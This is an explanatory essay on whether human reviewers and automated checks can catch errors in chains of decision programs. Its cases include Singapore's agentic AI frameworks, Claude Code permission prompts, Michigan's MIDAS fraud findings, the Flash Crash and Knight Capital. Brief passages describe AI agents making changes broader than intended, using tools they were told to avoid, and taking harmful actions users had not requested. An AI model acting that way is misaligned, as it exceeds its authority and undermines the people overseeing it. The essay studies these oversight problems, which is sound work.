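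Program A, which is wrong about one flag in five, would probably fail this test. But a program that isn't good enough to make a whole decision may be good enough to make part of it. In 2018 New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation, which covers people injured in accidents and handles about 2 million claims a year, planned to divide decisions this way. One model would estimate the chance that a claim deserved approval, and another its complexity. The system would accept straightforward claims automatically and send the rest to staff. It couldn't decline claims, so a mistake could cost the corporation money but couldn't lead it to reject an injured person's claim. The benefits office could likewise let a program cancel demands for repayment but require a person to send them.

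### One refund, step by step

Suppose the office discovers that program C has deducted money from people whose wages came late, and it has an AI agent work out the refunds. The agent can't move money itself. A separate payment system does that, and it accepts only requests that a checking program has approved. An IMF note on AI agents in payments includes this separation of decisions from execution among emerging safeguards.

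The director sets the limits before the agent starts. After finding that program C has taken three €50 deductions from the cook, the agent requests a €150 refund. The checking program runs four tests.

| Limit | The cook's request | What happens if a request fails |
|---|---|---|
| The office has used the bank account for at least 90 days | Same account for three years | A caseworker telephones the claimant |
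| The refund is at most €500 | €150 | A caseworker decides |
| The refund equals the deductions not yet repaid | The ledger shows €150 | The checker rejects the request |
| The day's refunds total at most €20,000 | €6,350, including hers | All refunds stop until the director restarts them |

The request passes, the payment system sends the money, and the office keeps a record of the request, the tests and the limits in force that day. If the checker breaks down, the payment system sends nothing. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from a Singapore government agency, recommends this default when an approval system fails or when an agent attempts something that no approval policy covers.

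The director can add other stopping conditions, much as stock exchanges pause trading after a sharp fall in prices. For example, the agent might halt if banks return ten refunds in one day.

Staff audit a sample of refunds every week, and they need evidence other than the agent's own log. In TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*, Markus Nispel of the networking company Extreme Networks imagines an agent that repairs a network at four in the morning and also makes three other changes, broader than anyone intended. Nothing flags the decisions behind those changes, and a person who reads the logs over breakfast assumes that all is well. The benefits office could easily make the same mistake if its auditors never compared the log with payslips and bank statements.

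### Singapore's two frameworks

Singapore published two frameworks in 2026 that describe arrangements of this kind. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) announced IMDA's framework, the broader of the two, in January. IMDA updated it in May and June, after more than 60 companies commented.

IMDA considers it impractical at scale for people to continuously oversee everything agents do. It recommends human approval at selected points, including irreversible actions such as payments, and behaviour far outside the usual range, such as a delivery route twice the median length. In one arrangement it describes, only payments above a set amount need approval. The benefits office treats the cook's refund this way.

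IMDA also prefers limits built into a system to instructions in a prompt, because an agent told not to use a tool may use it anyway if it has access. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company, applies this to its payroll agent. Each month the human resources director issues a digital authorisation that specifies which employee records the agent may use and sets limits on expense claims and the total transfer. Secure hardware compares every action with the authorisation and blocks anything outside it. The agent never receives anyone's salary or bank details.

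Another company in IMDA's guidance, Dayos, sorted its internal IT requests by how much harm an error would do, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. An agent handles the safest 60%, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits some of them afterwards. For the next 30%, the agent proposes a repair and an engineer approves it. The agent doesn't handle the last 10%, which includes security changes. Neither company's case study gives an error rate, so the two studies are better evidence of how to arrange checks than of how well the checks work.

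The financial framework is called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime, or SAFR. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published it with banks and technology companies on 3 July. According to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*, the framework responds to agents that work too fast for people to intervene. A check before execution gives each proposed action one of four outcomes: deny, escalate, execute automatically or observe. Fintech News Singapore's examples of actions such agents might take include payments, trading orders and credit approvals, so the framework covers decisions about people as well as transfers of money.

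SAFR is not binding, and Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect. MAS set out its expectations on 7 October in guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* reports that the guidelines take effect in stages in October 2027 and October 2028, and that MAS will consult in 2027 on further guidance on AI agents. Under the guidelines, a bank remains accountable for AI that another company built or runs. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* adds that a bank's risk assessment should consider how much autonomy a system has, and that lending and insurance decisions call for stricter controls.

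### The cost of review and the length of tasks

Human review can cost more than the AI it checks. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan, a technology officer at the software company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey estimate that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable costs of running an AI customer-service agent in banking, while use of the AI model made up 20% to 25%. If people reviewed only one case in ten and every review cost the same, these variable costs would fall by about two thirds. The real saving would probably be smaller, because people would be left with the hard cases.

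Pan expects the proportions to differ in other kinds of work, and the estimate leaves out the value of the reviewers' corrections. A check that costs three times as much as the model may still be worth the money if it prevents wrongful deductions from people's rent money. Pan advises finding out where intervention catches serious problems and where it only adds delay.

The case for automated checking has grown stronger as agents have taken on longer tasks. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months on its largely software tasks. The length was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up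 to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks with checkable answers.

A person who spends five minutes approving work that would take a skilled colleague days can't have examined much of it. A proper review might take a day, and the agent could finish several more tasks in that time. METR also found that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation, which is the kind of evidence Moor asked for. But nobody can safely leave such long tasks unchecked when the model fails half the time. METR's evidence also comes from work with clear standards, so it is weak evidence of how well a model would decide whether to pursue the cook's neighbour for money.

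### When the checker makes the same mistake

A checking program catches only the mistakes it doesn't share. Suppose the agent proposes 10,000 refunds and gets 200 of them wrong. A checker that misses 10% of errors lets 20 through. Now suppose that half of the 200 errors come from a fault in the tax records, which the checker also relies on. It misses all 100 of those and 10 of the others. A second checker that uses the same records hardly helps:

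| Wrong refunds that get through | No shared errors | Half the errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| One checker | 20 | 110 |
| Two checkers | 2 | 101 |

In safety engineering, a common-cause failure is a fault that defeats several safeguards at once. Expired documents were a likely source of such failures at Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company in IMDA's guidance. Its agent fills in security questionnaires, and a second language model checks, among other things, whether each answer fits the documents that the agent retrieved. During early development, the agent got some answers wrong because it relied on expired documents. A check against the retrieved documents can pass such an answer, because the answer fits them. The company solved the problem by organising its documents so that the agent used only current ones.

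A checker given only program B's output would also have passed the cook's original demand, because the label was valid, the amount was modest and 60% was above the cutoff. The rule against sending a demand when the match between records is less than 95% certain would have stopped it, but only because her employer had misspelt her surname. A much simpler program could have caught the mistake by checking her payslips. Giving a checker separate evidence therefore matters more than using separate software. IMDA suggests using agents to monitor other agents, but gives no figures on how often both make the same mistake.

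Sending unusual cases to a person doesn't solve this either. In *Should AI agents be making financial decisions?* (Mills, 2026), Maik Taro Wehmeyer, whose company Taktile sells decision software to banks and insurers, describes insurers that let routine claims proceed automatically and pass unusual ones to staff. But he thinks the industry should most fear an agent that gets something wrong "in a way that looks right". The cook's mismatch looked routine, so it wouldn't have gone to anyone for review. Wehmeyer recommends testing agents before use on past cases with known outcomes, which could reveal the late wages if the office had already corrected enough such cases.

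The problem grows if many organisations buy the same checker. The IMF note warns of correlated behaviour among payment agents, and a fault in a shared checker could let the same wrong payment through at every bank that uses it.

### Limits that nobody updates

Pan points out that agents act at machine speed while the policies that govern them still change at human speed. At an industry event, he asked a bank executive whether an agent's permissions could adjust immediately when circumstances changed. The executive said it was a hard question that the bank would have to study further.

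Caseworkers notice when a limit has become too strict because their queue fills up, but a limit that has become too loose may go unnoticed for months. The benefits office set its ceiling of €20,000 a day while it was clearing a backlog of refunds. Once the backlog is gone, ordinary refunds might come to €1,000 a day, and a fault or fraud could then send out 20 times the normal amount before the ceiling stopped it.

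IMDA recommends reviewing an agent's arrangements when the model, its tools, the law or the business changes, with a fuller review for riskier changes. This depends on somebody noticing the change. Terminal 3's monthly authorisation relies less on this because it covers only one payroll cycle, so the director must set the ceiling again each month. The benefits office could make its limits expire every quarter. But a director who renews 40 limits in one afternoon may examine them no more carefully than the approver examined her letters.

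### Who checks the checker

Another program acts on the checking program's verdict, so the principle that competent people must be able to intervene applies to that verdict too. The same question would arise if a third program checked the second.

Some tests are simple enough for people to verify completely in advance. Once an engineer has confirmed that the payment system refuses any refund above €500, nobody has to monitor that limit. IMDA prefers such fixed rules for riskier actions and reserves checks by AI models mainly for risks that are hard to define, such as harmful content. A model is often needed to assess whether a refund is justified, and it can be wrong in ways nobody has listed. The office therefore has to rely on the checker's record and on people who examine a sample of the cases it passed.

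A verdict's meaning can also change as it moves along the chain. "Passed" means that the cook's request met four tests. A manager or a later program may treat it as confirmation that the office owed her the money, just as program B treated a mismatch as a debt. IMDA recommends that agents exchange structured messages instead of free text, so that stray instructions are less likely to pass between them. That is sensible for security, but the message should also list the tests behind the verdict.

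Choosing the limits also involves the priorities that Moor reserved for people. Suppose the office lets a program send demands without review whenever it is at least 90% certain of the debt. If those percentages are accurate, the office accepts one wrongful demand for every nine correct ones among the cases just above the line. A lower threshold recovers more public money but harms more people who owe nothing. An agent might learn from past results and propose a new threshold. Wehmeyer would test the proposal on past decisions, have people approve it and let them reverse it if results got worse. The test would estimate how many wrongful demands each threshold would produce, but the director would still have to decide how many she was willing to send.

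## Do human reviewers catch a program's errors?

Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, asked 223 people about a city's efforts to detect illegal holiday rentals. Participants rated a person working with a program as more able and better intentioned than a program alone. These ratings do not show whether the person would catch more errors, which is a pressing question because organisations rely heavily on human checks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 AI systems in use, 74% of which depended mainly on human evaluation.

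### The Claude Code trial

The coding agent Claude Code can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports a test of whether people notice a dangerous request. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Approving it did no harm, and the vendor recorded each tester's answer.

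The testers rejected the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. An automated check called auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic's figures also show how far the two overlapped:

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

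Using both the testers and the automated check would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. The testers rejected about 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, which were the only ones where a backup could help.

Testers also did worse in longer sessions. They rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early on, but about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, although each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these rates compare different people rather than the same person over time.

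The trial is good evidence about people who approve commands while trying to get something else done. It is weaker evidence about a caseworker whose whole job is to review. The testers had no project of their own to lose, and a programmer protecting months of work might read more carefully. But people usually take more care when they know someone is evaluating them. The commands were also clearly dangerous, and more testers would probably have approved subtler ones.

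Anthropic doesn't report how often the automated check blocked harmless commands in the trial, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The company also built the check it was testing and had a commercial interest in the result.

Its data from ordinary use support the same conclusion but are harder to interpret. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, but most prompts are probably for harmless commands. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, so the groups may have been doing different work. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves.

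### Silent and visible errors

A failed test or an error message makes a reviewer's job much easier. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured the difference with 36 people who completed programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code with a defect that made the tests fail, and sometimes code with a silent defect, meaning one that the tests did not detect.

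Participants readily identified the faulty code when they could see a failure, but they often missed silent defects while feeling highly confident. They did check the code, but they either ran generic checks that could not expose the defect or found evidence of it and misread it, so laziness doesn't fully explain the misses.

The school cook's "overpayment, €450" is a silent defect of this kind. A caseworker can confirm that the amount follows from the mismatch without learning whether the cook owes it. A useful check has to give one result if the debt is real and another if it isn't.

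Better displays may not solve the problem. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that carries out tasks on the web. In the first, participants working with the agent wrongly answered a question about the savings from annual aquarium passes in ten of twelve attempts. A participant ordering food believed an entry in the agent's log that it had put three items in the cart, although the cart held two.

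For the last study, the researchers built a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve. In a study this small, a modest gain in accuracy could easily go undetected. People who missed an error with the new display were more confident that the agent was right than those who missed one with the old display. This is worrying because a reviewer who feels sure has little reason to look again. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's approach was reasonable.

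### Doctors, recruiters and lenders

Professionals also follow a program's wrong advice. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants. In one, 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions from a program. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. In another, 30 doctors read electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. Wrong automated diagnoses cut accuracy from 85% to 42% among doctors training in cardiology and from 86% to 27% among the other doctors.

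These drops in accuracy show what happens when the program is wrong, not how often patients would be harmed. Half of the single diagnoses in the electrocardiogram study were wrong, and no hospital would keep a program with that error rate. But doctors might check a more accurate program less closely.

Three of the studies found that people followed the program's advice when it fitted what they already believed, but had no general tendency to follow it. In one, participants decided whether to end teachers' contracts, and they acted on low scores more readily when the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name than a Dutch-sounding one.

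The European Commission's Joint Research Centre also studied prejudice in a large experiment, described in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. The researchers first had 528 people add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they could return borrowed money or keep it. The researchers used the results to train programs that predicted who would do well. The "fair" programs ignored gender and nationality. The "generic" programs used both, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

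In 2023, 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs to hire or lend to. Some decided alone, some had advice from a fair program, and some had advice from a generic program. The researchers told the group with the generic program that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were as likely to follow the generic program as the fair one. Those who decided alone favoured women. The fair program removed that preference, but professionals using the generic program discriminated against women despite the warning. The fair program did not reduce bias based on nationality.

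Gaudeul and colleagues nevertheless interpret their results as *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to rely on a program, rather than automation bias. Even when the program's overall grades differed by two points, people chose the applicant with the higher grade only about 55% of the time. Both findings can be true because a program can slightly influence thousands of choices without determining any of them. Reviewers who often overrule a program may therefore still pass on its bias.

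The way participants were paid complicates the result. They earned more if their chosen applicant performed well, and the generic programs predicted performance more accurately than the fair ones (about 91% against 85%). Someone who followed a generic program may have noticed the discrimination and gone along with it to earn more. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 participants, people said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. Showing the error more clearly won't change the decisions of reviewers with that motive.

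### Michigan's fraud findings

Few organisations have rechecked tens of thousands of their own decisions, but Michigan's unemployment agency did. US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* describes the agency's system, MIDAS, as a sequence of automated steps:

1. The program found a discrepancy between the wages an employer reported and the benefits a person claimed.
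2. It sent that person a questionnaire.
3. If the person did not reply within 10 or 14 days, or chose certain answers, fixed rules called logic trees produced a finding of intentional fraud.
4. The program sent out notices. If nobody appealed within 30 days, it demanded the money with a penalty and interest, and could then take tax refunds. After that the agency took part of the person's wages.

The best-known error rate for the automated findings, 93%, comes from an early partial review, in which the state re-examined 22,427 cases and found no fraud in 20,965 of them (Michigan Building Trades, *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims*, 2017). The final review allows a fairer comparison, with the agency reversing 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made by itself and 44% of the 22,589 that had gone to an investigator (Michigan Unemployment Insurance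 Agency, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017).

A gap of 41 percentage points suggests that the investigators helped, even if the two groups of cases weren't strictly comparable. Cases with staff involvement also included contact with the claimant, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), and that contact may explain part of the gap.

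It is also hard to tell what the staff did. Staff who made a fraud finding applied the same logic trees as the program. A staff member had opened three fraud cases against Kristen Mendyk, who sued over the system. But the records marked the findings as "batch", the agency's label for an automatic step, and the cases passed through the final stages within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. The agency's witness still said that an examiner had made the findings. If the agency counted many such cases as reviewed by staff, its 44% figure is a poor measure of what an attentive investigator can do.

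Most of the known errors in these cases came from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's practice of averaging wages over a quarter, which the US Department of Labor later disallowed. An investigator who followed the agency's policy would have made the same mistake as the program, however carefully they worked. According to the agency, in another 15% of the reversals in the interim results, staff reached the claimant and learned something new.

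The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reported that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but had not meant to commit fraud. A fraud finding could greatly increase what a person owed. The agency charged Patti Jo Cahoo, another of the people who sued, $7,095 for overpaid benefits and a penalty of $28,380.

### Why reviewers miss errors

When a program rarely makes errors, people have a reason to stop checking its output. If one permission prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and each takes ten seconds to read properly, a user who reads them all spends nearly three hours reading for each dangerous one. Someone who saw no danger last month may sensibly decide to use that time for something else. In interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held before their experiment, one participant described checking an AI tool's work at first and stopping once it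 had proved reliable.

In an experiment that Romeo and Conti review, people relied more on a program's suggestion when they had less time to decide after seeing it, and trusted their own judgment more when they had longer to study the case beforehand. The effect was weaker in a task that required spatial reasoning.

This pull is an example of *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to the first information one receives. A caseworker who reads "overpayment, €450" before opening the file starts by assuming there is a debt and looks for facts that fit. Being sceptical of the program does not necessarily prevent this. In one of the medical studies, radiologists rated advice as worse when they believed it came from an AI, but they still relied on it.

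The lack of independent information is the most serious of these problems for a decision chain. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes a weak form of the bias from a strong one. In the weak form, a user follows the program without consulting contrary evidence that is easy to reach. In the strong form, the user knows of that evidence and follows the program anyway. A caseworker who could open the wage records but doesn't shows the weak form. If she has read them and still approves the demand, she shows the strong form. But if the screen never displays February's wages and she can't look them up, she shows neither form, because she has nothing to compare the label with. A course on automation bias would not help her catch the error.

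People push back when they have something to compare a result with. According to Anthropic, users of Claude Code reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans it presents. Users know what they want built and can check a plan against that, whereas a single command in the middle of a task is hard to judge by itself. Users surely reject some plans as a matter of taste, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch errors.

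### What improves review

Romeo and Conti also cover experiments that tried to make people less dependent on a program's advice:

| What the researchers changed or compared | What they found |
|---|---|
| People judged the case before seeing the program's suggestion | They agreed with wrong suggestions less often |
| People had more time | The suggestion had less pull |
| Some staff had training in the subject | Nurses and doctors trained in wound care accepted less false advice |
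| People checked recommendations thoroughly | They made more accurate hiring decisions |
| Researchers warned people that the program could be wrong | People checked more |
| Researchers stressed people's responsibility for the decision | People did not check significantly more |
| The program explained its advice | People often trusted it more without becoming more accurate |

In one medical experiment, doctors who judged before seeing the program's advice sometimes clung to their own opinion when the program disagreed and was right. Doctors who saw the advice first made more accurate diagnoses overall, although wrong advice misled them more. The benefits office might still have reviewers judge first, since a wrongful demand does more harm than a missed overpayment.

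Reviewers don't necessarily prefer the software that best helps them catch errors. In one experiment, people had to decide before seeing a program's advice, wait for the advice or ask for it. All three reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but people preferred the explanations because they took less effort. An office that chose its software by asking caseworkers which screen they liked best could easily pick one that leaves them more likely to accept wrong advice.

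Teaching people about AI may lead them to rely on it too much if the teaching stops too soon. In one study, people who knew very little about AI tended to avoid it, those who knew a moderate amount relied on it too much, and those who knew a lot struck the best balance. People who saw a program's weaknesses first then underrated it, but they made fewer errors than those who saw its strengths first, which supports the advice to show reviewers real failures during training.

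Even experts have trouble noticing problems that a program fails to flag. Experienced radiologists were less likely than novices to accept a false warning about a mammogram, but radiologists at all levels of experience missed similar numbers of problems when the program gave no warning. A skilled caseworker may therefore be good at rejecting wrong flags but no better than a beginner at noticing a case the program should have flagged.

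A program can also help by picking out the cases it is likely to get wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To make both 76% reliable, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. The second system would save the benefits office almost a quarter of the reviewing time, which the office could not have predicted from the accuracy figures.

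Reviewers do sometimes catch a system's errors. Sterz and colleagues cite cases of this, though they call the research as a whole mixed. The child-welfare staff who overruled faulty risk scores are another example. They had correct information from another source and the freedom to act on it, both of which Michigan's investigators mostly lacked.

### One reviewer and one program

Most of these experiments paired one person with one program. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) reports three X-ray experiments that come closer to a chain of programs, in which a scientist worked with a lead agent and several other AI agents. The researchers traced which member of the team introduced each error and which caught it. Corrections in which the scientist caught another member's error made up 18% of all corrections in the first experiment, 8% in the second and 18%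 in the third. The lead agent's shares were 18%, 25% and 22%.

The scientist and the agents tended to catch different errors. Agents often found problems in code and logs, while the scientist checked whether the results made physical sense. Between 59% and 68% of corrections involved more than one participant, so they can't be credited to a single reviewer. These percentages cover only corrected errors, so they don't measure how many errors everyone missed.

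A chain of programs could make review harder in ways that these studies did not test. Romeo and Conti report that people carry trust over from one AI system to the next, which they rarely do with human colleagues. A caseworker who has found program A reliable might therefore trust program B too. She might also take agreement between the programs' outputs as confirmation that they are correct. In the cook's file, the label, the amount and the draft letter agree only because they all come from the same mismatch.

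Experiments also need a right answer to count errors against. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that the supplier of a hiring program and the employer using it may disagree about what a fair result would be. When they do, it is hard to show that a reviewer was wrong to follow the program, and expert testimony seems to be the only workable proof for now. The same difficulty arises in deciding whether to show the cook's neighbour leniency. An experiment could measure how often caseworkers agree with the program about her, but not how often they are right.

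For cases like the cook's, the benefits office could run the missing experiment itself. It could take old cases with known outcomes and randomly assign caseworkers to review them either between programs A and B or between B and C. Half of each group would also see the full wage records. The office would count the wrongful demands, the real overpayments that caseworkers let go and the hours they spent. If caseworkers with the wage records did equally well at both points, the office could leave its checkpoint where it is and spend its money on showing caseworkers those records.

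## Can a person step in before the next program acts?

A caseworker who can see February's wages may recognise that the school cook owes nothing, but this helps her only if it happens before program C takes her money. Somebody has to notice that something is wrong, work out what to do, and do it. Call the times for detection, judgment and action D, J and A, and let H be the time from the start of the fault until it causes harm that nobody can undo. A person can prevent that harm only if

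D + J + A < H

In the benefits office, H is long because program C waits 28 days after sending the letter before it deducts anything. A person could check February's wages and cancel the debt in a few minutes, but the office still fails the test because nobody is checking, which makes D unlimited.

A long list of cases also takes time to review. At ten minutes each, a caseworker could examine only 30 of 400 demands between noon and five o'clock.

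People have much less time in financial markets and air defence, where H can be minutes or seconds and the next program may act before anyone understands what the last one did.

### A selling program and a five-second pause

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices that were already down more than 4% fell another 5 to 6% within minutes and then recovered almost as quickly. Two federal regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), traced this "Flash Crash" to trading programs that reacted to one another. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited summary of their report, which times the events to the second:

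1. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-Mini is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 share index. The program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.
2. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very quickly and hold little for long, probably bought many of the first contracts. From 2:41 they began selling them again.
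3. This trading raised the volume, so the company's program sold faster.
4. In 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts, mostly with each other, but added only about 200 to their holdings.
5. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

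The selling program treated volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales, but traders were largely passing the same contracts around. The company had made a sale of this size before, using people and several programs that took price and time into account. The first 75,000 contracts in that earlier sale took more than five hours to sell, while the whole sale on 6 May took about 20 minutes.

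The E-Mini's price fell by about 3% in four minutes and then by another 1.7% in 15 seconds. A trader could see the first fall as it happened, but would have struggled to tell whether it came from bad data, somebody's mistake or a real disaster. During the second, there was hardly time to read the screen. The exchange's safeguard responded to a dangerous pattern regardless of its cause, which people could judge afterwards.

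A five-second pause leaves very little time for human judgment. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credits the pause with letting traders enter, change or cancel orders, though programs probably did most of this. The regulators, SEC and CFTC (2010), add that the pause gave algorithms time to reset. They also date the start of the rebound to it, although one event can't prove that the pause caused the recovery. An advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but doubted that five seconds would be enough after a major news event, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

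The cause of the crash is more contested. Waddell & Reed, the firm widely blamed for the sale, said the market normally absorbs such trades easily and that the price had risen during its selling (FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*). *The Flash Crash*, a study of trading records, found that high-frequency traders behaved as they had on the previous three days and did not cause the fall. People had equally little time to respond under either account.

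A separate crisis in individual shares shows how a pause can fail. Many trading firms had programs that stopped automatically after a sharp price move so that staff could assess the situation. The staff checked their data and their losses, and some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Meanwhile, the stock market stayed open without these firms' offers to buy. Some firms switched to manual trading but couldn't keep up with nearly ten times the usual volume. A few shares traded for a cent and others for $100,000, because the only remaining offers were placeholders that nobody had expected to use.

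Each firm had gained time for its own staff, but the rest of the chain was still running. The pause in the E-Mini stopped everyone from trading it. By about 3 p.m. most share prices had returned to normal, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. The cancellations undid some of the harm, but anyone who had sold at a 50% discount still lost money.

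### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker involved in about a tenth of all trading in American shares, had much longer to respond but still lost more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a small installation mistake led to the loss.

Knight's order router, SMARS, received customers' orders from other programs, split them into smaller ones and sent those to the markets. In late July a technician installed new code on seven of its eight servers but missed the eighth, which still held Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the flag that had once activated Power Peg, so an order carrying that flag activated the new function on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

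Power Peg used to count the shares bought or sold and stop when an order was complete. Knight moved that counter elsewhere in 2005 and never retested Power Peg. The eighth server therefore kept sending orders for purchases and sales that were already complete. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that they were complete, but that information never reached SMARS, the router. SMARS produced 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes.

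People had information early enough to prevent all of this. From about 8:01 a.m., almost an hour and a half before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent 97 emails to a group of staff, naming SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". But Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

Soon after the market opened, senior staff at Knight saw large holdings building up in one account. Their monitoring screen didn't show the account's limit, so they had to remember it, and the screen lagged when trading was heavy. The account also combined trades from several sources, which made it hard to tell where the holdings came from. Staff were therefore slow to judge the problem, and Knight stayed connected to the markets while its technicians looked for the fault.

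One attempted repair made the problem worse. Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers began to run Power Peg too. A hurried intervention can increase the harm, so J has to include enough time to be reasonably sure of the remedy. Disconnecting the router would have been safer because staff could have done it without knowing the cause, but Knight had no procedure for deciding when to do so.

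The losses averaged about $10 million for each minute of faulty trading. When harm builds up like this, people who are too late to prevent the first losses can still prevent later ones. Disconnecting after five minutes might have saved most of the money.

An automatic limit could have stopped the trading sooner. The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight hadn't linked it to anything that could stop orders. By the end, the firm had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold about $3.15 billion of others. If those positions had grown evenly, they would have passed $2 million in about a second. A limit that low might also have stopped legitimate trading on busy days, but even one a hundred times higher would have taken effect within two minutes.

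### One minute in a Patriot battery

Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them and fires missiles at those it identifies as threats. In semi-automatic mode an operator has to authorise each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people.

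The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading straight for the Patriot crew. The system's radio request for identification got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had lost power. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired.

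That minute might have been enough if the crew had had better information. The inquiry found that the system's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were much broader than the known Iraqi threat required. The battery had no codes loaded for a second identification signal, and its own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the aircraft around them. The inquiry also thought a short delay would probably have saved the Tornado, because its path was changing and the system would have reclassified it.

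But waiting looked dangerous because the object, if it was a missile, might kill the crew. They therefore faced a second deadline that traders at Knight did not. Requiring human approval before anything happens prevents a mistaken shot while the person decides, but it doesn't stop an incoming missile. When doing nothing can also cause irreversible harm, the person has to judge before either deadline passes.

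The crew's training taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Some of the skills officers needed to follow other aircraft had atrophied during 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles, according to an army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The army psychologist John Hawley was asked afterwards how crews could stay alert through what a general called "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

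The other aircraft was a US Navy F-18. According to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), commanders had added a human step after the loss of the Tornado. They left the system in automatic mode but put its launchers on standby, so it couldn't fire until somebody made a launcher ready. Then radar interference produced a false track that the system classified as a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready."

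The officer meant the crews to prepare, but the units below him were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. Its missile searched for a target that didn't exist and found the F-18. The system required a human act so that a person could judge whether to fire. The officer gave the order before he had made that judgment, because he either didn't know or didn't remember that it amounted to permission to fire.

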